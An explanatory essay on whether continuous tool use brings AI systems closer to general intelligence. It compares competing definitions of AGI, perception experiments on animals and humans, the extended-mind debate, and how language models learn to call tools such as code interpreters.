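# Are tool-using AI systems a step toward general intelligence?

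## What tool use, continuous operation and general intelligence mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that is competent across the range of things people can do or learn to do. Researchers disagree about its exact definition, how to measure it and how close existing systems come. Since at least 2022, part of that disagreement has concerned tools. Early language models took in text and produced text. Companies have since connected such models to search engines, code interpreters and web browsers, and let them use these tools for many steps in a row. Some people think that a system that works through tools, much as a person works through senses and instruments, differs in kind from one that answers isolated questions, and that this difference brings it closer to general intelligence. Others reply that these systems are too slow to keep up with a changing world,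 too specialised, or too dependent on software that people built around them.

Part of this disagreement is about definitions. "Continuous" can refer to at least three different properties, and tools matter a great deal under some definitions of "general intelligence" and hardly at all under others.

### One request, two systems

Suppose someone types: find and book the cheapest train tomorrow that arrives before noon.

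An isolated-task system takes one complete problem, returns one answer and then halts. At its centre is the model, a trained neural network that receives a request as text and produces a reply as text. Asked about a train trip, the model may sensibly reply that slow trains tend to cost less and that fares rise close to departure. But its knowledge of fares ends with its training data, and it cannot check today's remaining seats or buy a ticket. CIOL's *OpenAI Acquires Travel Startup Odessia as Agentic AI Expands* (2026) lists what a real booking needs besides an itinerary: live inventory, reliable prices, booking systems and a way to pay.

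Another system may contain the same model and add a browser. The browser is a tool, which is anything outside the model that the model can operate and read from, such as a code interpreter or a robot arm. The model still produces only text, but some of that text is now a request in a fixed format, such as a request to open a page or press the search button. A program around the model, called the harness, carries out the request in the browser and passes the resulting page back as text or a screenshot. A tool call is one request together with its result.

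For the train, the model's first call opens the railway's site, the second fills in the stations and the date, and another returns a list of trains. The cheapest train arrives at 12:10, so the model opens the second cheapest next. That fare has sold out, so the model goes back to the list. Nobody wrote this sequence in advance, since each step depends on what the last page showed.

The context window is the limited amount of text, images and tool results that a model can process at once. It has to hold everything the model takes into account at that moment, including the pages it has seen so far and its own earlier steps. A train booking fits easily, but for a week of work the harness usually has to shorten the history (compaction) or keep notes elsewhere.

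By late 2026, one consumer product offers both kinds of behaviour. According to NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT Can Now Fill Out Forms And Send Messages In Chrome* (2026), ChatGPT's Chat mode answers using information from the user's open browser tabs, while its Work mode takes control of the tabs to fill in forms or send messages. Even Chat mode reads from outside the model, so the idea of a pure isolated-task system is now somewhat idealised.

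When an AI agent books something, much of the payment process happens outside the model. Business Today's *Your chatbot just got a credit card* describes ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced in November 2026 for some subscribers in the United States. The agent finds the item and prepares the checkout screen, the user approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan, and the card network then issues a single-use token that stands in for the card number. The model does the search and fills in the forms, while ordinary software and the user do the rest.

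### Three senses of "continuous"

The train booking is continuous in the sense that the system calls tools repeatedly, choosing each call in light of earlier results. Ordinary assistants can do this too. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks* describes a July 2025 release that could already switch between a visual browser, a text browser, a terminal and direct connections to other programs while keeping track of the context. But being able to work this way does not make an assistant reliable. In a test by The Verge, cited in The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips*, none of the AI browsers tested handled complex tasks reliably, though the test predates the products of late 2026.

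A request to watch a fare until Friday and buy the ticket if it drops below thirty euros calls for persistent operation, in which the system keeps its state and goals over hours or days. Persistence is separate from tool use. A system could make fifty tool calls in four minutes and then forget them, while another could check one web page each morning for a year. Ordinary assistants are only partly persistent, and some of their limits come from permissions rather than ability. Each purchase with ChatGPT Wallet, for example, needs its own approval. Khaama Press' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI-Powered Shopping* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans eventually to let users delegate purchases in advance, within set amounts, product categories and periods.

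The remaining sense is perceiving and acting at the same time. While a model is producing its next click, the fare on the page may change or a window may pop up over the button. A person would see this happen, but a typical assistant works in turns and gets no new information until the next tool result arrives. VentureBeat's *Is AI leaving the era of "turn-based" chat?* describes this as normal for business systems in 2026, which can't analyse anything until somebody completes a turn. Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* presents an alternative in which input and output run as continuous streams cut into very short slices, and the model can keep listening and speaking during a search. This is still an exception among the assistants people ordinarily use.

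Much of the published evidence about tool use does not cover this third property. *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) points out that most test environments for screen-based agents pause between actions. A high score in them is therefore no evidence that an agent can keep up with a changing scene.

### Four definitions of general intelligence

The definition most favourable to tools came from Adept, a start-up that was building a tool-using system. *ACT-1* (2022), its announcement of a model for operating software, proposed defining general intelligence as the ability to do "anything a human can do in front of a computer". Adept thought the practical path to this was to train a model to use every existing software tool and web application.

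ACT-1 worked through a Chrome extension that gave the model a custom rendering of the visible page. The model responded by clicking, typing or scrolling, and the cycle repeated. *Startup Adept shows off universal AI software control via text input*, published by The Decoder, describes a demonstration in which ACT-1 searched a property site for a house in Houston for a family of four, for at most $600,000. In another, it found a refrigerator on Craigslist and contacted the seller through Gmail. When ACT-1 got a spreadsheet formula wrong, it corrected the mistake after one hint from the user. Adept had sped up the videos and conceded that the system could be made much faster. The announcement gives no success rates, so it is better evidence of Adept's aims than of ACT-1's typical performance.

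Under Adept's definition, general intelligence is nearly all tool use, because a system must do everything through a screen, keyboard and mouse. But it also requires skill at the work itself. A person who knows every button in an accounting program can still be a bad accountant, and "anything a human can do" at a computer includes accounting. The definition also doesn't address learning, such as whether a system trained on every existing program could use a new one.

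ARC Prize, a foundation that runs AI benchmarks and competitions, defines general intelligence entirely by learning. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), it reserves the term AGI for a system that can learn any skill people can, as efficiently as they do. The idea goes back to François Chollet, a co-founder, who in 2019 defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some scope of tasks, relative to its priors (what it starts with), its experience and how hard the generalisation is. The definition adjusts for these factors because skill alone can mislead. With unlimited training data, as ARC Prize puts it, developers can "buy" a level of skill, which hides how well the system generalises.

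On this view, a tool is one more thing to learn. A system earns little credit for booking a ticket on a site that resembles thousands in its training data, but it would earn much more for using an unfamiliar foreign railway's site with about as many wrong clicks as a first-time human visitor would make. The foundation applies this principle in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a test that counts moves in unfamiliar games.

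Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, grade systems by level instead of setting a single threshold. They rate performance from 0 to 5, where level 2, "Competent", means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults and level 5 means outperforming everyone. They also classify breadth as narrow or general, where "general" covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023 they placed the leading language models at level 1 in the general category. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel find a two-valued scale of breadth too coarse and propose five levels. Their objection matters for tool use because a system that gains a hundred new kinds of task through a browser may not move on a two-valued scale.

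Morris and colleagues want to judge AI systems by their capabilities, not by the processes behind them. This seems to imply that a correct sum counts equally whether the network or a calculator produced it, though they do not quite say so. They leave open whether the *humans* in the comparison should have tools too, such as whether to compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids. They also rate autonomy on a separate scale from intelligence, so giving a system a browser and letting it act is partly a decision about deployment. A fully self-driving car must perceive and act without a break, yet on their account it would probably still be narrow AI, so continuity in the third sense evidently does not make a system general.

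In March 2026, a Google DeepMind group that included Morris addressed tool use directly in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). They propose testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose the inner workings and the parts may be hard to separate. They admit that the intelligence attributed to a model then depends, awkwardly, on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools also invalidate some tests, since a test of historical knowledge no longer measures memory if the system can search the web. At a minimum, they recommend giving the human participants the same tools.

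Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, go the other way. For them AGI is an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from about a century of statistical work on ability tests. Ten abilities count for 10% each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both got zero for storing new memories. (Newer models have since replaced both.)

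Under this definition, operating a tool adds almost nothing to the score. Perhaps the closest item in the test battery is the speed of moving a mouse pointer, which is worth 1% and on which GPT-5 scored zero. Using a search engine to make up for poor recall counts as a workaround that hides a gap. Booking a train flawlessly would not itself raise the score, but remembering a month later, unprompted, that the traveller hates early departures is the kind of ability the memory tests measure. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of general intelligence, observes that this one excludes autonomous agency and never states whether performance in response to a prompt is enough.

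Adept would not object to a model that cannot multiply but reliably opens a calculator. Burnell and colleagues would credit the system if the people it was compared with also had calculators. ARC Prize would be interested in how much training the model needed to learn to use the calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues would count the model's inability to do arithmetic as a gap. Experiments on the model cannot settle which of them is right, because they agree about what it can do.

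### What "a meaningful step" could mean

Calling continuous tool use a meaningful step toward general intelligence might mean that general intelligence requires it. Under Adept's definition, this is trivially true. Under ARC Prize's, it is indirectly true, since people learn to use tools and a system that can learn any human skill must be able to learn that one. Under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, it looks false, because a system could in principle score 100% without calling a tool. Even where the claim holds, it is modest, because a system can have one necessary component of general intelligence and still lack most of the others.

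It might mean instead that tool use is sufficient, so that any good enough tool user is a general intelligence. This is much harder to defend. Morris and colleagues note that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system cannot is enough to show that the system is *not* an AGI at a given level, but no short list of successes is enough to show that it is one. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) builds on the same idea, that an extreme deficit in one ability usually impairs a person's overall functioning. If this is also true of machines, excellent tool use cannot make up for a score of zero in another ability.

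The claim might instead be that success with tools is evidence that the rest of general intelligence is near. This is a weaker claim than that tool use is sufficient, and a more interesting one, because measurements can count for or against it. A long job in a browser seems to require perception, planning, memory and recovery from mistakes, so a system that finishes such jobs presumably has some of each. Inferring other abilities from success at some tasks is fairly safe with people, because people who are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others. It is less safe with machines, since GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. Burnell and colleagues expect each of their ten faculties to matter for some part of real-world performance, but they say the empirical work to show this has yet to be done.

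## The argument that continuous tool use differs in kind

A browser obviously makes a model more useful, but it takes a further argument to show that continuous tool use makes a system different in kind. Supporters of that view draw on robotics, on the psychology of perception and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to reach a goal. The whole argument goes roughly like this:

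1. A system shows intelligence by controlling a situation, which means bringing about what it aims at even when circumstances vary.
2. Controlling a situation requires a closed loop, in which the system acts, observes what happened and chooses its next action accordingly.
3. A system in such a loop can seek information that it lacks, correct its mistakes and extend its own abilities.
4. An isolated-task system can do none of these things.
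5. Therefore a system that works continuously through tools differs in kind from an isolated-task system, and is nearer to general intelligence.

The conclusion claims both that continuous tool use differs in kind and that it brings a system nearer to general intelligence, but the premises directly support only the first claim. A thermostat works in a closed loop because it measures the temperature, switches the heating on and measures again. A model that answers exam questions does not, yet nobody would call the thermostat nearer to general intelligence. The second claim therefore has to be limited to systems that are otherwise alike, such as the same model with and without a browser. It also requires the assumption that the abilities in premise 3 are among those the model most lacks.

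### One answer and a policy

An isolated-task system computes a function, y = f(x), where x is the complete problem and y is the answer. A tool-using system follows a policy, π, which is a rule that picks each action from the history so far:

aₜ = π(o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ)

Here oₜ is the observation at step t and aₜ is the action. In the train booking, o₁ is the user's request, a₁ opens the railway's site, o₂ is the page that loads, and so on until the last action, which is the reply to the user.

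If the system stops after its first action, the history contains only o₁, so the formula becomes a₁ = π(o₁). Writing x for o₁, y for a₁ and f for π gives y = f(x) again. An isolated-task system is therefore the one-step case of a tool-using system.

At each step of a loop, a language model receives one text (the history) and returns one text (the next action), which is the same sort of computation it performs when it answers a single question. The network need not change, but the system's outputs now help determine its later inputs. When the model browses the web, for example, the page it receives depends on the link it chose. Any difference in kind has to come from what this dependence makes possible.

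A system could write out a complete plan in a single answer ("if the 11:40 has sold out, try the 11:15") and leave someone else to carry it out, but the plan can become very long. Suppose a job takes ten steps and each action can produce any of ten different pages. The plan needs one first action, ten second actions, a hundred third actions and so on, or 1,111,111,111 entries in all, while a system that sees each page before choosing its next action chooses only ten. A short program can replace the full plan if the pages follow a pattern, and ordinary automation scripts work this way, but they tend to break when a page appears that the programmer did not foresee.

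The essayist Gwern gives a related argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. In that essay, a "Tool AI" is one that serves people as a tool, by informing or advising them without acting, rather than one that uses tools. An "Agent AI" acts on its own. An Agent AI can always behave as a Tool AI by only communicating, so the best Agent AI must do at least as well as the best Tool AI. Gwern adds that the Agent AI needs enough data to learn when acting does not help, and a long enough future to benefit from exploration. Even under these conditions, the proof does not show how large the advantage is, and Gwern concedes that a reader could accept the proof and still think the two equally intelligent.

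Gwern uses examples from statistics to show that the advantage is often large. A trial that checks its results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the sample that a fixed design would need. A design that shifts its measurements toward the quantities that turn out to be hard to estimate can gain 50% or more over one that divides them evenly. In another example, if each person joining a queue compares two queues and picks the better one, the longest expected delay is much shorter than if everyone joins at random, but comparing three or more adds only a little. These gains are useful, though most look like differences of degree. The billion-entry plan is more extreme, and it only arises when each step depends on surprises in the step before.

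### Kittens, cameras and rakes

If control requires a closed loop, one might expect animals that never act to perceive badly as well. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes the classic experiment, from 1963. The psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein reared kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day in a lighted carousel. One kitten in each pair could walk, and a mechanism linked to its movements carried the other around, so both received equivalent visual stimulation. After eight weeks, Held and Hein tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", which has a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, while the passengers showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that an animal needs to move itself to develop visual skills of this kind.

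If they were right, a system that only watches recordings of someone else using a browser would miss something, even if it saw every page. But other researchers had trouble replicating the result. In a later experiment, some passive kittens watched toy cars, while others drove a go-cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Kittens in both groups passed the cliff test without having walked. Bermejo and colleagues report that this suggests the original passengers failed because they paid less attention to their surroundings.

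Even this does not settle the matter. Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, point out that every kitten could still move its head and eyes, so none was fully passive. They also mention that the kittens carried in Held and Hein's experiment may have seen the drop clearly but not learned how to move their legs in response.

Held's other experiments may be more relevant to tools. People wearing prisms that shifted their view to one side learned to compensate when they walked about, but not when an experimenter pushed them in a wheelchair. They also failed to compensate when they controlled the wheelchair themselves. Kittens that used one eye while walking and the other while being carried later passed the cliff test with the first eye and failed it with the second. So even if closed loops allow learning that watching does not, that learning may be quite narrow,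 which is a problem for any argument from closed loops to generality.

The physician and neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues studied people who perceived a room through an instrument. *Seeing with the skin* (White, Saunders and colleagues, 1970) describes a television camera connected to 400 small vibrators, set in a 20-by-20 grid in the back of a dental chair. Each vibrator buzzed when its part of the picture was bright. The participants, some blind from birth and others sighted but blindfolded, had to tell a circle, a square and a triangle apart by the feeling on their backs.

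With the camera fixed and no correction, participants were still near chance after 60 trials. With correction, they reached 60% after 54 trials and took about six seconds per answer. When they could also turn the camera themselves, they got every answer right in the third block of 18 trials, taking a second or less for each. They reported feelings on their backs when the camera was fixed, but objects in front of them when they moved it. Some ducked when a turn of the zoom lever suddenly enlarged the image. White and colleagues suggested that people attribute sensations to a stable outside world when the sensations change in step with their own movements of the sensor.

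White and colleagues found that experienced blind participants could judge whether stripes were vertical or horizontal without moving the camera much, and were about as fast and accurate as sighted people looking at a screen. This corrected the team's earlier view that people could recognise almost no shapes through a fixed camera. On a harder task, judging which edge of a tilted checkerboard was farther away, all the experienced blind participants scanned with the camera. So the value of the loop depended on the task and on how practised the user was.

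Froese and Ortiz-Garin distinguish two explanations for results like these. On the *instrumental* view, movement helps because it changes what the perceiver senses in useful ways, and the same changes would help just as much if something else produced them. On the *constitutive* view, the perceiver's own control of the movement is part of what makes the experience perception. Most experiments cannot tell these views apart, because taking control away from a participant also disrupts the relation between movement and sensation.

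To get around this, they attached two hand-held devices to one sliding bar. Each device turned the distance to an object into vibration. One participant moved the bar while the other rested a hand on the second device, so both made the same motion and felt the same vibrations. Thirty-five pairs judged which of two objects was wider, and the results gave no evidence for the constitutive view over the instrumental one. The experiment was a pilot, and several participants said they had used strategies that did not involve spatial perception, so it does not refute the constitutive view either.

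The same distinction applies to AI. If the instrumental view is right, a tool-using system benefits because its actions fetch the right data, and an isolated-task system given the same data would do equally well. On the constitutive view, data alone would never be enough. The evidence on perception so far seems to support only the weaker, instrumental view.

In the other well-known experiment, *Coding of modified body schema during tool use by macaque postcentral neurones*, Iriki, Tanaka and Iwamura (1996) trained macaques to pull in distant food with a rake and recorded from neurons that respond both to touch on the hand and to things seen near it. While the monkeys used the rake, the area of space in which a visual object triggered these neurons grew to include the whole length of the rake or the space that the monkeys could now reach. *Triadic (ecological, neural, cognitive) niche construction*,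 a later account by the same research group, says the monkeys had needed two weeks of training. *The parietal lobe evolution and the emergence of material culture* reports that the effect faded when a monkey reached for the food with its hand instead.

Researchers usually interpret this as the brain adding the rake to its map of the body. But the recordings also fit the more modest interpretation that the brain updates its map of the *space* within reach. In The Scientist's *Tool use alters brain's map of body*, Arbib raises this objection to a similar study of people. In either case, the monkeys gained a longer reach, and nothing in the recordings suggests that they became better at problems unrelated to rakes.

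### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further than the claim that brains represent tools, arguing that a tool can literally be part of its user's mind. Their best-known example compares two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so if we say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, we should say the same of Otto before he opened the notebook.

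"The Extended Mind" does not claim that every object someone uses becomes part of the mind. Otto always has his notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds there without further checking. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it down. A web page that a model opens once during a booking would fail most of these conditions. A file of notes that a system writes itself and consults in every session would come closer, so the analogy fits persistent operation better than repeated tool use.

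Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) and later work that Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to a mind with being part of one, an error they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. They illustrate it with a joke in which a pencil thinks that two plus two is four because it was coupled to a mathematician. They also think that a notebook lacks what makes a process cognitive. Its marks have meaning only because people use them in a certain way, whereas mental states, on their view, have meaning of their own. Human memory also has specific features that a notebook lacks, such as better recall for the first and last items on a list.

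Clark answered that coupling alone was never supposed to be enough, and that the notebook counts as part of Otto's mind because of the role its contents play in guiding his behaviour. The disagreement is therefore about whether playing that role is enough to make something part of a mind, or whether it must also be the right sort of process. People can disagree about this while agreeing on every fact about where Otto goes and how he gets there.

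Whether a tool can be part of a mind makes little difference to the argument about AI. If Adams and Aizawa are right, a model's search engine is not part of its mind, but the model can still use it to find out whether a train has seats. If Clark and Chalmers are right, the search engine may under some conditions belong to a larger cognitive system, but that system is not necessarily more general. Otto's notebook lets him remember about as well as Inga does, and nobody suggests that it makes him a different kind of thinker.

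### What people have claimed about AI

The hope that tools might lead to general competence is older than language models. In 1995 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson wrote that intelligent programs need to learn which tools and knowledge suit their problems and how to use them. St. Amant and Wood (2005), in *Tool Use for Autonomous Agents*, applied this idea to physical tools and called tool-using agents "habile". The 2005 thesis *Effective Tool Use in a Habile Agent* describes one such agent, a Sony Aibo robot that could pick up a stick and use it to reach objects beyond its normal range. The thesis cites Iriki's work with macaques as part of its motivation.

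St. Amant and Wood separate tools that change the world, such as a hammer, from instruments that provide information, such as a magnifying glass. They add tools that hold things steady, such as a clamp, and tools that mark things, such as a carpenter's pencil. In the train booking, the list of fares works as an instrument, while the payment button changes the world.

They also propose a "tooling test" of intelligence, in which the subject first uses simple tools, then makes or modifies tools, then works with tools whose mechanism it cannot see, and finally helps a partner whose goal it has to guess. Passing a later stage is evidence of greater intelligence than passing an earlier one. The test treats tool use as a way to *measure* intelligence, which is a more careful claim than that using tools makes a system intelligent. This care is needed because, as in one of their own examples, some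 wasps pound down earth with a pebble. That counts as tool use under the standard definition in animal research, although these wasps have very simple nervous systems and cannot learn the behaviour.

Gwern makes the stronger claim that Agent AIs will be better at inference and learning as well as at acting, because methods that learn to choose actions can also learn to choose which data to study, how long to compute and when to consult a database. But many of the "actions" Gwern lists take place inside the network or during its training. The list supports the value of choosing adaptively in general, and only some of its examples involve tools such as a browser or a code interpreter.

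Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, come closest to claiming a difference in kind, but they group short bursts of tool use with plain answers. Both belong to the old era, in which a user asks a question and the system answers, "perhaps after a few thinking steps or tool-use actions", with little or nothing carried over to the next conversation. They contrast this with an agent that learns continuously from a single stream of actions and observations lasting months or years.

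The paper also proposes that the agent's rewards come from consequences in the world rather than a person's opinion of its actions. Its example is a health assistant that learns from the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. If experts only judge whether its advice looks good, it can never discover better advice that they don't appreciate. Much of this is a research programme, and the paper does not test such an agent.

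*AGI is Here*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, argues for nearly the opposite view. It lists four requirements for AGI: thinking, planning, achieving goals, and enough flexibility to attempt most human tasks. It holds that two new models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, clearly met the first three. On the fourth, it attributes their inability to make a peanut butter sandwich more to their harnesses than to the models. On this view, the model already has the general ability, and tools only allow it to be used. The author later told commenters that he was not trying to make a rigorous argument about what counts as AGI.

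Several commenters were sceptical. One observed that the author mostly used the models for programming, which they were best designed for, and that they were much less competent elsewhere. Another raised long-range planning and continual learning from experience, and argued that summarising or looking up old text can only partly substitute for them. A third replied that a weak form of continual learning might already exist, since a system can update its own notes and written skills. This exchange took place in early 2026 and the models have since changed, but people still disagree about whether notes can substitute for learning. The later section on learning from use discusses this disagreement.

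### How well the premises hold up

Premise 1, which ties intelligence to control, is reasonable as a claim about evidence. St. Amant and Wood imagine aliens landing on Earth in a working spaceship, which would be strong evidence of intelligence even if nobody could communicate with them. The premise is less plausible as a claim about what intelligence is. A paralysed mathematician who can only answer questions controls very little, but we would not call her less intelligent than before. Control also does not guarantee much intelligence, as the thermostat and the wasp show. The premise does not need "continuous" in any of its three senses. Whether it is true depends on the definition of intelligence, and it is probably false under the one Hendrycks and colleagues propose, which scores a list of mental abilities.

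Premise 2 is true only of situations that are hard to predict. A baker who knows her oven can set a timer and leave, and a correct program can control a machine without checking on it. The less predictable the situation is, the more often the controller needs to look. Repeated tool use is enough when the situation changes little between actions, as with a railway's website. Otherwise the loop has to be fast, and in some cases the system must perceive and act at the same time. *Seeing with the Brain* (Bach-y-Rita, Tyler and Kaczmarek, 2003) reports that users of the tactile camera could bat a ball as it rolled off a table with over 95% accuracy. A system that got one snapshot every few seconds would struggle to do this.

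Premise 3 groups together abilities that have different requirements. To seek information and correct mistakes, a system must use tools repeatedly and be able to learn from the results. St. Amant and Wood describe a capuchin monkey with a bundle of reeds that was too thick to fit into a tube containing food. The monkey sensibly unwrapped the tape that held the reeds together, but then tried to push the food out with the tape. It was in a closed loop and saw the result of everything it did, but this feedback did not enable it to judge which of its ideas were sensible. Similarly, a model may click the same unresponsive button five times even though it sees the result each time.

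A system must operate persistently to extend its own abilities, because something has to remain after a task ends, such as a note, a program the system wrote for itself or a change in its network. Most of Silver and Sutton's case concerns this part of premise 3, so evidence that systems can now handle long tasks only partly supports their case.

Premise 4, that an isolated-task system can do none of this, is too strong. A model that reasons at length before answering can notice and fix an arithmetic mistake without any tool. Silver and Sutton themselves grant that such a model can in principle carry out any algorithm, since it can keep adding text to its context and reading it back. An isolated-task system can also take part in a loop that runs through people. Google Maps is a standard example of software that only advises, but Gwern notes that countless drivers follow its directions and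 so change the traffic. Similarly, a chatbot gets feedback on its advice when a user tries it, reports that it failed and asks again.

A narrower version of premise 4 survives. An isolated-task system cannot obtain an observation that depends on something it has just done. A model can work out that 17 × 23 is 391 by thinking longer, but it cannot find out that way whether the 11:40 still has seats. Silver and Sutton make the same point with a historical example. An agent trained only on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. Moving beyond each way of thinking required experiments, and nobody could have worked out their results by reasoning better within the old framework.

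With premise 4 narrowed in this way, the argument establishes a difference in kind in what information a system can get. Whether this brings the system nearer to general intelligence is a separate question, and Silver and Sutton's own account of AI's history gives a reason for doubt. For years, the systems that learned most thoroughly from acting and observing were reinforcement-learning programs such as AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go and discovered new strategies in both. These programs had closed loops only within games and other well-defined problems, and their success did not extend to the open-ended problems of ordinary life. Today's language models gained their wide range of abilities from training on human writing, with almost no such loop.

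Silver and Sutton think the two can be combined, and their best example is AlphaProof, a system for formal mathematics. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs, produced a hundred million more by interacting with proof-checking software, and then reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that a loop can take a system far beyond the human examples it began with. But AlphaProof's improvement was in mathematics, the field it started in, where software can check every step.

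## How a tool call works and what it adds to a model

For an example of a tool call, suppose a user asks for 48,317 × 72,946, and the harness offers the model a code interpreter, which runs short programs written in Python.

### One call, step by step

The harness first puts a description of the tool into the context window. The description typically gives the tool's name, a sentence about what it does, and the inputs it needs, in this case some Python code. The model processes this description as text, like the user's question. Adding or removing a tool doesn't change the network itself.

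The model then writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Here it writes a request in the format the harness expects, though it could have started on the answer directly. The request names the interpreter and contains the code `print(48317 * 72946)`. The multiplication has not been done yet, because the model has only written the code for it.

The harness recognises the request, pauses the model, runs the code and gets 3,524,531,882. It adds this number to the end of the context and restarts the model. The model now continues a text that contains the correct product, so it only has to copy the number into a sentence.

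Without the interpreter, the model could use long multiplication, writing out five partial products (289,902; 1,932,680; 43,485,300; 96,634,000; and 3,382,190,000) and adding them up. The partial products and the answer have 49 digits in total, and one wrong digit usually makes the answer wrong. A model that got each digit right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would get the whole product right only about 61% of the time.

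Tool use can also go wrong. The model might not use the interpreter at all. It might also type 48,371 for 48,317, or multiply where a word problem calls for division, and the interpreter would then return the correct result of the wrong calculation. Failed calls can also cause problems in later steps, presumably because the model continues to read them. *PruneTIR* (2026) proposes a way to remove such calls while the model is working, without further training.

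### How models learn to call tools

Early systems relied on demonstrations in the prompt, or on training a small model to imitate a stronger one's tool use. According to *TInR* (2026), models taught in these ways struggled with new tasks and unfamiliar tools, so researchers turned to reinforcement learning.

An older method, *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), gives an exact rule for when a call is useful. The researchers started with GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and wrote a handful of example calls for each of five tools, including a calculator and a Wikipedia search. GPT-J then inserted possible calls into a large collection of ordinary web text, and software ran them all. Most of these calls were useless, so the method needed a filter.

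The filter uses the model's *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. For a call at position i in a text x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the loss on the words that follow is:

L(z) = −Σ wⱼ₋ᵢ · log p(xⱼ | z, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁), summed over j from i to n

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, z is any extra text shown to the model beforehand, and w is a set of weights that favours the tokens right after the call. Schick and colleagues compared two quantities:

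- L⁺ is the loss when z contains the call and its result.
- L⁻ is the loss when z is empty or when z contains the call without its result, whichever is lower.

They kept the call only if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that they set for each tool. Taking the lower of the two losses for L⁻ matters because a question can give away part of its own answer. A call passes only if the *result* helps.

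One of the paper's examples is the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", with a call to the calculator just before "29%". Suppose the result raises the model's probability for "29" from 5% to 80% and changes nothing else. The loss on that token falls from about 3.00 to 0.22. The first token after a call has a weight of one third, so the weighted reduction in loss, L⁻ − L⁺, is about 0.92. The call would pass a threshold of 0.5 but fail one of 1.0. The filter kept 3,680 examples with calculator calls at a threshold of 0.5, 994 at 1.0, and 138 at 2.0.

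Schick and colleagues then trained GPT-J on the texts with the remaining calls included. Nobody had to label which calls were good. But the method rewards calls that help predict existing text, rather than calls that help finish a job. In their tests, they allowed Toolformer at most one call per input so that it would not get stuck calling tools forever.

Current training usually scores a whole *trajectory*, the complete record of an attempt, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls, their results and the final answer. As Varoquaux (2025) explains in *AI agents that use tools*, the system tries different sequences of steps on many tasks, and if it succeeds at the end, it learns that the sequence was a good one. Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, see this as a shift from tool use that programmers scripted to tool use that the model learns. One of their examples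 is OpenAI's o3, which learned when and how to call tools as part of its reasoning.

In a common version of this training, the model attempts the same problem several times, and software gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then calculates each attempt's *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

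If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the successful attempts, including the tool calls, more likely and the tokens in the failures less likely. If calling the interpreter tends to lead to right answers, the model will do it more often without being told to.

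ReTool and ToRL, two methods from 2025, apply reinforcement learning to models with a code interpreter. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) describes ReTool as needing relatively little data and ToRL as an attempt to extend such training to harder problems. A related method, Search-R1, trains models to search while they reason. It excludes the retrieved text from the loss, which makes sense because the model did not write it.

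Lin and Xu's model tended to do most of its reasoning in text and call the interpreter only near the end, so they tried giving correct attempts a bonus for calling it earlier. Training collapsed because of a side effect of the advantage formula. When every attempt in a group is correct, they all have the same basic reward, and subtracting the average cancels it. Only differences in the bonus remain, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies them. About half of the attempts then get a negative advantage just because they called the interpreter later than average.

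They fixed this by calculating the advantage from correctness alone, then adding a small, capped adjustment. On AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, the first call moved from around token 4,000 to around token 1,000, and the average number of rounds of code per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3. On one difficult problem, the median number of calls rose from 2 to 13. Yet the model's accuracy showed no statistically significant change. This is only one small model on one kind of task, but the result is a reason not to treat the number of tool calls as a measure of ability.

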